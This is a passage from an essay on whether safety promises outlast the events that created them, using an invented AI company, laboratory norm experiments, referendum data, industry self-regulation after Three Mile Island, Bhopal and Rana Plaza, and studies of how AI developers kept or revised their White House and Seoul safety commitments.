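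The political scientist Herman Schwartz objects that the formal theory of path dependence lumps unlike mechanisms together. Naming D is part of the answer. Rixen and Viola share some of his concern, and they quote Paul David, one of the theory's founders, who called path dependence only "a label for a particular class of dynamic phenomena". Their narrower definition prevents outside pressures from being counted as loops, but it does not fully answer Schwartz, because customers' demands and a line of like-minded successors could both meet it. Beyer's complaint about the bare label therefore still applies, and the analyst has to say which of these two mechanisms sustains Tarn's promise.

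### Promises that change while they seem to last

The tests so far assume that the promise is either in force or not. Thelen has long doubted this kind of assumption, and the House of Lords shows why. Mahoney and Thelen recount that the Labour Party wanted to abolish the chamber when the party began in 1900, but never did. Successive governments instead cut the chamber's powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones. By 2006 the House of Lords had kept its name but changed from an assembly of aristocrats into a notable defender of civil liberties.

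Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways such change happens. Displacement is the most visible, since people replace the old rules with new ones.

Layering means adding new rules to old ones. Tarn's product manager might do this by adding an exemption for small updates. European conservatives did it with public pensions. They could not dismantle the pensions, so they added voluntary private schemes alongside them, hoping that the private schemes would gradually take a larger role.

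Drift occurs when circumstances change and nobody updates a rule to match. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats with it, which helped keep the party in power. At Tarn, the laboratory might keep asking chatbots about pathogens after the company had turned to software agents that run laboratory equipment.

Conversion happens when people reinterpret a rule without changing it. The YMCA, for instance, gradually turned from a mainly religious mission to broader community work. Tarn's managers could convert its promise by deciding that an "outside laboratory" includes one in which Tarn owns a large share.

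Drift and conversion can happen without any change to a policy's text, so comparing two versions can miss both. When a rule's defenders can block changes, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if the rule leaves little discretion and drift if it leaves a lot. When the defenders are weak, the expected change is displacement for strict rules and conversion for loose ones. So at a company with a powerful safety team and a precisely worded promise, an outsider should look for new exemptions. If the team is weak and the wording vague, it is more useful to find out what the company now counts as keeping the promise.

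Gradual change can also strengthen a rule. In 1964 Congress deliberately created a weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

Mahoney and Thelen go further and deny that institutions are automatic or self-reinforcing at all. They cite Dan Slater's study of Indonesia under Suharto, whose long rule depended on actively building different coalitions at different times. But a self-reinforcing loop can run through people's efforts, as it does when Tarn's testing office defends the promise. The testers are closer to a constant cause only if they would campaign just as hard and as well without what the promise gives them. The objection is stronger as a point about measurement. To know whether Y has recurred,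 an analyst has to compare what the promise makes Tarn do now with what it made Tarn do at the start.

### Support that wears away

In the numerical illustration, Tarn kept honoring a promise while support for it declined. Greif and Laitin use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, to explain how an institution can cause such a decline itself. An institution is self-enforcing if each person does best by following it, given what the others are doing. Analysts usually separate parameters, which are fixed from outside, from variables, which the institution determines. Greif and Laitin add quasi-parameters, which the institution gradually changes. People do not notice these small changes or do not grasp what they imply, so their behavior stays the same for a long time. An analyst can therefore treat a quasi-parameter as fixed in the short run but has to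 treat it as changing in the long run.

One of their examples of a quasi-parameter is the age structure of a country with public pensions. Pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children. The growing share of old people lowers the expected payoff from the scheme, but it also means more voters favor it.

Two arrangements can also look equally secure at first when only one of them is self-sustaining. Medieval Venice and Genoa both rested on agreements among powerful clans, had similar-looking governments, and at first enjoyed order and growing trade. Greif and Laitin argue that Venice's institutions reinforced themselves but Genoa's did not, and that Genoa fell into civil war and economic stagnation as a result.

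At Tarn, the quasi-parameter is most likely how dangerous managers think the models are. Each clean report makes them a little more confident that the models are safe. After ten clean reports the test may seem pointless, and a modest delay is enough to end it. Greif and Laitin expect such changes to look abrupt even though they develop over years, typically because a crisis reveals that the old behavior no longer makes sense.

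Mahoney and Thelen object that nobody can tell in advance which features will turn out to be quasi-parameters. Greif and Laitin accept that the distinction rests on observation, which limits what their theory can predict. The theory can still guide an investigation. An analyst with access to Tarn could ask its managers at every release how long a delay they would accept to run the test. If the answer fell from six weeks to four and then to two, the promise would be losing support, even though Tarn had never missed a test.

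Some turning points do not produce even a briefly stable institution. Michael Bernhard's *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015) examines junctures after which regimes replace one another in rapid succession, and looks for the causal mechanisms behind that instability. Similarly, a company might promise outside tests after an incident, switch to an internal panel under a new chief executive, and announce a public register of risks a year later. On any given day, an observer would find a safety promise in force. Stinchcombe's diagram allows for this, since an X may produce a Y that never produces a D. But a researcher who studies only promises that have lasted will overestimate how often incidents start loops.

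### Must the first event be a matter of chance?

Mahoney's definition of path dependence, as quoted by Understanding Society, also requires opening events that "cannot be explained on the basis of prior historical conditions". Many corporate promises would fail this requirement. If experts had warned for years that chatbots might give dangerous advice, neither the incident at Tarn nor a promise in response was much of a surprise.

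Thelen thinks that models built on the QWERTY story exaggerate the role of chance at the start. Politics rarely starts from scratch, and scholars of critical junctures often trace different outcomes to earlier differences. Capoccia takes a middle position. Following Isaiah Berlin, he treats contingency as what could have happened within the limits that earlier conditions set. The analyst has to find out who made the decision, what options they really had, and how close they came to choosing another. One of his examples is Thomas Ertman's account of the British Reform Act of 1832. People had demanded parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century, but it took a series of decisions by a few politicians to bring it about. Marl's four-to-three vote was contingent in this sense, even if the incident was predictable.

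Stinchcombe's distinction between creating and sustaining causes requires only that the creating cause, X, stops and its effect, Y, continues, so it requires neither version. X can be entirely predictable. The track across the lawn can outlast the roadworks that created it even if the council scheduled them ten years ahead.

Chance does make it easier to show that a loop exists. If Tarn made its promise because its founder is cautious, and the founder still runs the company, the same caution may explain why Tarn keeps it. The founder would then be a constant cause, and the incident would only have prompted the promise. When a decision could easily have gone the other way, there is less reason to suspect that one lasting cause explains both why the promise was made and why it survived. A promise that passed by one vote is therefore a better test case than one everybody at the company had wanted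 for years, although the same loop could sustain either.

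## Do rules and safety promises outlast their causes outside AI?

Tarn is invented, so it can show how a promise might outlast its cause but not whether real rules do. Psychologists have tested this by starting false traditions in a laboratory and then removing the people who started them. An economist has tracked hundreds of policies that barely passed or barely failed at the polls. Industries that adopted safety rules after a disaster are closer to the AI companies' situation, but their histories are harder to interpret.

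### A false judgment in a dark room

A small, still point of light in a completely dark room seems to move, an illusion called the autokinetic effect. Because the light never moves, people can't check their estimates of how far it seems to move, so they rely heavily on what others in the room say.

In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the illusion to start a tradition. In one version, four people called out estimates in a group. Three were plants who worked for the experimenters and said 15 or 16 inches. People in groups without plants said about 4 inches. After each round, a newcomer replaced one plant. By the fourth round the plants had gone, and newcomers could learn the high estimate only from earlier newcomers. Here the plants are X, the high estimate is Y, and D is what a newcomer hears from the people already in the room.

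Jacobs and Campbell thought their strongest conditions might produce a tradition that lasted undiminished. The high estimates lasted several rounds after the plants had left, but they fell steeply toward the ordinary 4 inches, and starting with more plants made little clear difference. Newcomers picked up the high estimates and passed them on, but each guessed slightly lower than the people already there, and the small reductions added up.

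MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), argued that the planted estimate had been too strange to last, because ordinary estimates spread over about seven inches and the plants' estimates had stayed within two. So they repeated the experiment with plants whose estimates varied more naturally, in a mild version (9 to 15 inches, centered on 12) and a strong one (15 to 21 inches, centered on 18). Each group had four male high school students who did not know one another, and each student made 30 estimates a round. After the last plant left, the groups continued for eight more rounds, with one student replaced each time.

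| Round without plants | Mild version: average estimate | Mild version: share within the plants' range | Strong version: average estimate | Strong version: share within the plants' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 inches | 91% | 15.9 inches | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 inches | 83% | 13.1 inches | 28% |
| 4 | 9.9 inches | 72% | 8.2 inches | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 inches | 37% | 7.0 inches | 1% |
| 8 | 7.3 inches | 27% | 6.5 inches | 2% |

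Groups that never had a plant averaged 4.6 inches in their eighth round. Relative to that baseline, the mild exaggeration shrank from 6.6 inches to 2.7, so on average about 88 percent of it remained after each round. The strong exaggeration shrank from 11.3 inches to 1.9, so on average about 78 percent remained after each round, with most of the loss early on. These percentages are rough estimates of *a* × *b* in Stinchcombe's loop, and both are below 1.

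Still, the loop had a considerable effect. By the fourth round without plants, none of the students had ever sat with one, so they knew the high estimate only second-hand or less directly. Yet in the mild version, 72 percent of their estimates fell within the range the plants had set.

The experimenters ran only two groups in each version, and the students had nothing at stake. MacNeil and Sherif pointed out that people hold on to political and religious attitudes for much longer, even when conditions no longer suit them. The experiment may therefore understate how long a rule lasts when people care about it. It may also overstate how long a burdensome rule lasts, because the students could say "12 inches" as easily as "4".

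MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which some procedures took more effort to follow than others. Three men each had to name a number from 0 to 10, without conferring, so that the numbers added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, and the experimenters assigned each group an easy or a complicated one. Groups given an easy procedure kept it through all 11 generations of players, although others were just as easy. Groups given a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation.

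The experimenters explained the group's procedure to every newcomer, which was a constant cause in Stinchcombe's sense. This teaching alone could have kept the easy procedures alive, so their survival is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Players abandoned the complicated procedures even though the experimenters kept teaching them, which is more informative. A burdensome rule may need more than a reminder to each new recruit.

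How fast newcomers arrive probably matters too. MacNeil and Sherif recall an old custom in the United States Army, in which enlisted men addressed officers in the third person, asking whether the lieutenant wanted his coffee. Old soldiers taught it to the first draftees of the Second World War with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still spoke that way. The custom faded partly because so many civilians joined and partly because more enlisted men could now expect to become officers. A fast-growing AI developer is more like the wartime army than like the groups in the experiments, where a quarter of the members changed each round.

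### Titles and offices

In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker used the same illusion to test whether people pass on a judgment more faithfully when the setting seems official. Some participants thought the person beside them was just another individual. Others believed they were part of an organization, and in the most official version one member held a named office, "light operator". Zucker examined how closely newcomers adopted the judgment they heard, whether they kept to it, and whether they resisted an attempt to change it.

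The judgment lasted better the more official the setting was. Zucker concluded in a later review, *Institutional Theories of Organization* (1987), that people easily pass institutional practices on to newcomers, keep them up for long periods without further justification, and resist changing them. On this evidence, a safety test written into a company's release procedure, under a named officer, should survive staff changes better than one that rests on a founder's remark.

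But the participants may have deferred to the light operator because they assumed that someone with a title knew more about the light. Zucker's review lists such a difference in information as a competing interpretation of resistance to change. The experimenters also supplied the organization and the office, so the experiment can show that an official setting slows the decay, but not what keeps a setting official. At a company, the title of the officer in charge of testing lasts only as long as management wants it to.

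Outside the laboratory, the reasons people give for a rule can change while the rule stays. Zucker's example, from research with Pamela Tolbert, is civil service reform in American cities. Early supporters justified it as a cure for political bosses and corruption, but later supporters described it as something any modern, efficient government must have. By then a city could adopt the reform without ever having had a political boss, so the original cause no longer explained why the practice lasted or spread.

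### Policies that barely passed

A policy that wins 50.1 percent of the vote has hardly more public support than one that wins 49.9 percent, and rain on polling day might have reversed either result. Places where a measure barely passed should therefore resemble, on average, places where one barely failed. If the policies that barely passed are in force much more often decades later, passing must have made the difference. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It extends the reasoning about Marl's four-to-three decision to hundreds of votes.

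The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford, applied the method to more than 800 U.S. state policies that had faced close referendums since 1900. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later, according to the abstract publicized in Cowen (2023), *Persistence in policy*. For example, if 30% of the policies that narrowly failed were in force after 40 years, more than 70% of those that narrowly passed would be.

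This is the best evidence here that a nearly accidental event can have effects that last for generations. Lasting public opinion can't easily explain the gap, since opinion was almost the same on both sides of the line. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in American legislation and in referendums abroad. The effect at 100 years seems to be about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 percent support, because they would probably have passed later anyway.

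Laws last much better than the students' estimates of a moving light, partly because a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas the students had to produce their estimate again in every round. A safety commitment is like a law in one way and like the estimates in another. The document stays on the company's website, unchanged, until somebody edits it or takes it down, but someone has to run the test again for every new model. So even if only inertia protected a commitment, we should expect the document to outlast the practice.

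The referendum results don't show whether policies last through inertia or through a loop. A policy might survive because repeal never reached the top of anyone's agenda, or because the policy created supporters who defend it. Freitas-Groff also found that policies persisted less if they affected more people directly or had received more news coverage. That would fit inertia, since more people have a reason to reopen the question when a policy is widely noticed, but a loop could also be weaker where more people disagree. A policy's being in force is also weak evidence that officials enforce it.

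A company can change its own policy more easily than a state can repeal a law, but this difference may matter less than it seems. Presidents can revoke executive orders on their own, and Freitas-Groff mentions research finding that they do so even less often than legislatures repeal laws. The research does not show what would have happened without the orders. Freitas-Groff also suggests that policies persist less when people can negotiate over their content, which is a stronger reason to doubt that company policies last as laws do. In Congress, failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form. Almost everything in a company's safety policy is similarly negotiable, including which tests to run, what score counts as dangerous and how long a release must wait.

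### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates each plant using teams that include staff from other operators. The accident was the creating cause. The operators also had reason to fear that another accident anywhere would hurt them all.

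In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) draws on his work to explain why. Few companies took part, and regulation limited the competition between them. The institute could also rely on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice revealed its own assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

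By the test in the previous section, the commission is a constant cause, because it already existed in 1979 and would have continued without the institute. But the institute also made the commission a greater threat to careless operators. Its inspectors learned things that a regulator might have missed, and every operator knew that the institute could pass them on. This added pressure came from the institute's own work, and each round of visits could renew it. The sustaining cause was therefore probably a mixture of a constant outside threat and a self-renewing loop that strengthened it.

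If Rees is right, both the document and the practice lasted. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the institute, because all the American operators belonged to it and there were no non-members to compare them with. The regulator was also pressing them to improve.

There are also few leading AI developers, which should help. The economist Mancur Olson argued that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to pay more than their share of its cost. But AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, whereas a utility in Ohio lost no customers when one in Georgia restarted a reactor sooner. Inspectors can also return to the same reactor for decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

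### After Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its Responsible Care program in October 1989. The nearly five-year delay suggests that the accident was only part of the creating cause. King and Lenox recount that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered when others failed. Nash observes that only industries that the public and government distrust have adopted such environmental codes.

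Every member of the association had to adopt the program, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to organize certain activities but did not set results they had to achieve. For accidents, the program later required managers to assess the risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and talk to the surrounding community, but not to adopt any particular technology or meet any level of performance (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*).

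In the 1990s, members graded their own progress once a year. The chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether the program nevertheless made companies cleaner. They used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated each plant's expected releases from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual releases were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

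Firms with worse scores were more likely to belong to the program. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to the rest of their branch. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Its rate of improvement rose after the program began, but members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

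The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to speed improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. That comparison had little data to draw on, because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more accurately at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The program also covered matters not measured in these records, such as worker accidents. Still, no version of the analysis showed that members improved faster.

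The document lasted while the practice it was supposed to improve barely changed, which is an example of decoupling. King and Lenox's account of why companies joined helps explain how this could continue. Membership worked as a kind of insurance, because a company that was accused of pollution or had an accident could say that it followed the industry's accepted practice. This protection lasted as long as outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones. Each company that joined also made membership look more normal, which made it a little more awkward for others to stay out. Such a feedback loop would keep the program going without making anybody reduce emissions, and it might even lessen the pressure to do so.

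The trade association had another reason to be content with the document. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, but the chemical companies shared a reputation, which an association can protect by changing what people think, without reducing pollution. AI developers similarly share a reputation, since one company's embarrassing chatbot can make people suspicious of them all.

The program eventually kept its name but replaced some of its old clauses with stricter ones, after outsiders had shown publicly that the old ones were not working. In 2002 an industry spokesman answered the criticism by pointing out that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program now had third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*,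 King cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the program.

That would have been impossible without the federal records. King and Lenox note that they were studying one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules. They could also follow the same chemicals for ten years. A similar study of AI developers would need a measure of danger that stayed meaningful from one generation of models to the next, and companies would have to report it even when the results were unflattering.

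### Do penalties help or hurt?

King and Lenox conclude that an industry's own rules probably need explicit penalties administered by informed outsiders. The underlying problem, described in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), is that all members suffer when an industry fails to control itself, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

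Zucker, by contrast, argues in the 1987 review that sanctions tend to weaken an institution because they imply that attractive alternatives exist. If people follow a rule because they have never thought of doing otherwise, a penalty shows them that they could.

Both arguments can be right about different rules. A student in the dark room gains nothing by saying 4 inches instead of 12, and a threat might well have made the student wonder why anyone needed it. A chemical company saves money by putting off new equipment, and its managers know this without a reminder. Most of the AI commitments that matter are like the second case, because testing and waiting take time that a rival can use, so the record of Responsible Care is the better guide to them. Zucker's argument applies better to habits that take little effort, such as publishing a standard safety report with each model, which people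 may keep up as long as nobody makes an issue of them.

Comparing nuclear power with chemicals can't show what the penalties contributed, because the industries also differed in their number of firms, strength of competition and regulators' powers. A better comparison would be between two agreements in one industry that had the same trigger and differed mainly in whether anyone could enforce them.

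### After Rana Plaza

Something close to that comparison exists in Bangladesh. On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within three months, clothing brands had created two agreements to inspect and repair the factories that supplied them.

The brands that signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh were mostly European. It was a contract with two international union federations, which could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. A group of North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. No union was a party to the Alliance, so none could enforce it. Both agreements were to run for five years.

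The unions used their power in 2016, when they took two brands to arbitration. Both cases ended in settlements, one of them worth more than $2 million. Joining the Accord had been voluntary, but once a brand had signed, its promise no longer depended on the goodwill of its later managers. Enforcement by the unions was a constant cause for the length of the contract.

The Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018, after five years, and some of its members started a successor called Nirapon. The Accord's supporters had signed a transitional agreement in June 2017, while the first one was still running, and it took effect in 2018. In 2021 they negotiated a new binding agreement, the International Accord, which they later extended to Pakistan. They did this even though factory owners and the government in Bangladesh wanted the foreign inspectors to leave. Partly because of their resistance,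 a local council took over the inspections in 2020, and factory owners sit on it alongside brands and unions.

The first contract did not require anyone to sign another, so something else must have sustained the Accord after 2018. It was most likely the kind of power loop that kept Tarn's testing office going. The first contract had given the unions a formal role, experience of winning cases and detailed knowledge of the factories, all of which they could use to press for another. The Alliance created no comparable party with both a reason to demand renewal and the means to get it.

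The comparison is limited, however, because the brands chose which agreement to join. Many North American companies were worried about lawsuits at home, while many European brands were more used to dealing with unions. These differences could explain both why a brand accepted a binding contract and why it later renewed it. The end of the Alliance was also not necessarily a failure. Its leaders said that the factories had completed more than 90 percent of the required repairs, and they had never promised to stay longer.

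| Agreement | Creating cause | Probable sustaining cause | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute | Three Mile Island, 1979 | A regulator with power to act, and inspections that informed it | Document and, by Rees's account, practice |
| Responsible Care | Public distrust, deepened by Bhopal | The protection that membership gave to a company's reputation, and later pressure from critics | The program itself; stricter clauses replaced some old ones; little sign of better practice in the 1990s |
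| Bangladesh Accord | Rana Plaza, 2013 | Unions that could enforce the contract and press for a new one | Document and binding clause, in renewed form; inspections, under a local council |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Rana Plaza, 2013 | The members' own five-year undertaking | No document or clause after 2018, though some members continued through Nirapon |

King, who spent years on these questions, says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained". Four agreements are too few to settle the question, but they suggest looking for someone outside the company who can find out whether it has kept its promise and make trouble for it if it has not.

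The garment agreements also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because much of what they required was construction work. A factory that had put in fire doors and strengthened its columns was still safer after the Alliance closed, even if no inspector came back. An AI company has to start testing again with each new model, even if it tested the last one thoroughly.

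## How much of what AI developers promised has survived?

The pledges AI companies made to governments at the White House in July 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024 are among their best-documented promises.

### Pledges made under pressure

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By May 2023 the White House had called in the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the dangers of AI. On July 21 these four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight pledges. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which is kept in AGORA, an archive of AI policy texts, lists their terms. Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release, publish what the models can and cannot do, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

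The companies had reason to think that law would follow. Congress was already debating bills and federal officials were considering rules, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. President Biden's staff announced a coming executive order along with the pledges. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action". The companies undertook to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

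Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That removed the most visible threat behind the developers' pledges, but nobody withdrew the pledges.

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit that produced the Seoul pledge, amid warnings about deepfakes and election manipulation and calls for international standards, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the drafters modelled the pledge on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. Among other things, the companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France; not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set; and to disclose publicly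 any change in their approach and the reasons for it (AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

The French summit took place on February 10 and 11, 2025, and the deadline clearly prompted many signatories to publish their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists the date of every published framework. Meta's first one appeared on February 3, G42's on February 6, Microsoft's on February 8, Amazon's on February 9, xAI's draft on February 10 and Cohere's on February 11. Nvidia was six days late. No new companies appear on the list after that. In November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

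The pressure produced a burst of first frameworks around the deadline, and none after Nvidia's. February 2025 is therefore a reasonable end date for the creating cause, at least for the companies that wrote a framework because of Seoul. The end was not clear-cut, because Europe and California soon began to attach legal duties to these frameworks.

### Conduct while the pressure lasted

Wang and colleagues checked how far companies had acted on the White House pledges. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text, and searched the public record of all sixteen signatories (Apple had joined in July 2024). Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed it had done what it promised.

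The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, although both groups had more than fifteen months to act.

Companies did best on the promises that already suited them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to describe a product to sell it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies could not show that they had done anything to meet that promise.

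A company could score zero without having broken its promise, because most of the pledges did not require publication, and describing security in detail may help an attacker. The scoring was generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Since nobody had scored the companies before July 2023, the results can't show whether the pledges changed anything.

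Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, three weeks before Trump rescinded the executive order, so their scores describe what companies did while still under government pressure. They found that companies had visibly carried out only about half of what they promised. Companies may never have started on the rest, in which case it could not have lapsed later.

A promise made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 also had a slow start. Four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

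### Following each clause from one version to the next

Zhu examined what happens to the promises in a safety framework when the company revises it. Twelve developers have published frameworks, but only seven have issued labelled revisions, nineteen in total. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions clause by clause.

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer version that governed the same thing, even if the numbering or wording had changed. Zhu then classified the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated. A relocated commitment survived only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Commitments in the newer version with no counterpart in the older one counted as added.

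A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Suppose Tarn had written that it "will send every new model to an outside laboratory". Changing "will" to "may" would make the promise less binding. Changing "every new model" to "every major new model" would narrow what it covers, and dropping "outside" would change who does the testing. Changing "send" to "submit" would not be material.

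The twelve older versions contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment again each time the company revised the document. The companies materially changed 306 of them, and 230 of those changes, or 75 percent, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. They also added 173 new commitments.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Commitments in older versions | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
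|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 142 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 72 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

The 75 percent is a share of the changes, not of all commitments. Of all 536 commitments, revisions weakened or removed about 43 percent, left another 43 percent unchanged, and strengthened 14 percent. These figures probably overstate how much a typical revision changes, because Zhu left out most of Anthropic's smaller updates. In the one small update that Zhu traced separately, Anthropic kept 56 of 60 existing commitments unchanged.

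The companies usually weakened a promise rather than deleting it. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation from the developer, Zhu counted 148 weakened commitments, 31 removed and 8 relocated. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In its first framework, OpenAI said it would continue to enable outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The second leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion.

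Anthropic and OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated nearly three-quarters of the commitments in the versions Zhu traced, while Meta and Microsoft did so with less than a quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI were also the first to publish frameworks, in 2023, when nobody had much experience of running the tests. The counts are consistent with two explanations. Early promises may have needed more correction, or they may have been more demanding and so harder to keep once the companies' models came close to the thresholds.

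Meta's 2026 revision, by contrast, strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. But such counts weight every clause equally, so a company could look stricter after adding ten minor duties and dropping its most important promise.

Zhu's codebook also slightly raises the share of weakenings, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a revision made it stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these 54 cases, the share is 70 percent. Dropping any one company leaves the share between 67 and 78 percent, so no single developer produces the pattern.

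Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found changes in the same direction by a different method. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Two companies revised their frameworks during the scoring, and some of each company's scores fell. xAI had committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards, but six months later it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model.

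In these two comparisons, the weakenings also lowered scores on a scale that other people had designed, which shows that they are not just a product of Zhu's rules. The comparisons are not fully independent confirmation, though, because Zhu used several of the same changes to calibrate the coding.

### What the companies told their readers

The Seoul signatories promised to explain their changes. Zhu took the eight revisions that had an explanation and checked whether someone who read only that explanation would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. By this strict measure, the explanations did not identify 64 percent of 392 material changes. On a lenient measure, which accepts a general mention of the kind of commitment affected, the figure was 30 percent. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed.

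Long explanations did not help much in identifying what had changed. Anthropic's account of its largest revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was ending its promise to pause, but by the strict measure it left 67 percent of the changes unidentified. A 358-word list from Google DeepMind left 48 percent unidentified. For most of its revisions, Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison of the two texts that shows every change, but it did not publish one for its largest revision.

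Companies can also change a document without issuing a new version. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its February framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. One comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, which described how specialists in a large organization lose sight of the combined effect of their separate decisions. If that happened here, the people writing the list of changes would record the ones they had in mind and miss the rest, whether those were weakenings or strengthenings. The other explanation, decoupling, fits the gap better, because a company trying to keep up appearances has reason to mention what it strengthens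 and leave out what it weakens. But Zhu does not infer that anyone intended to hide the changes.

The evidence for that gap is weaker than the evidence that most changes were weakenings. Under the lenient measure, the gap nearly disappears, at 33 percent versus 30 percent. It therefore depends largely on distinguishing clear announcements from vague ones, which is where human or machine coders are most likely to disagree.

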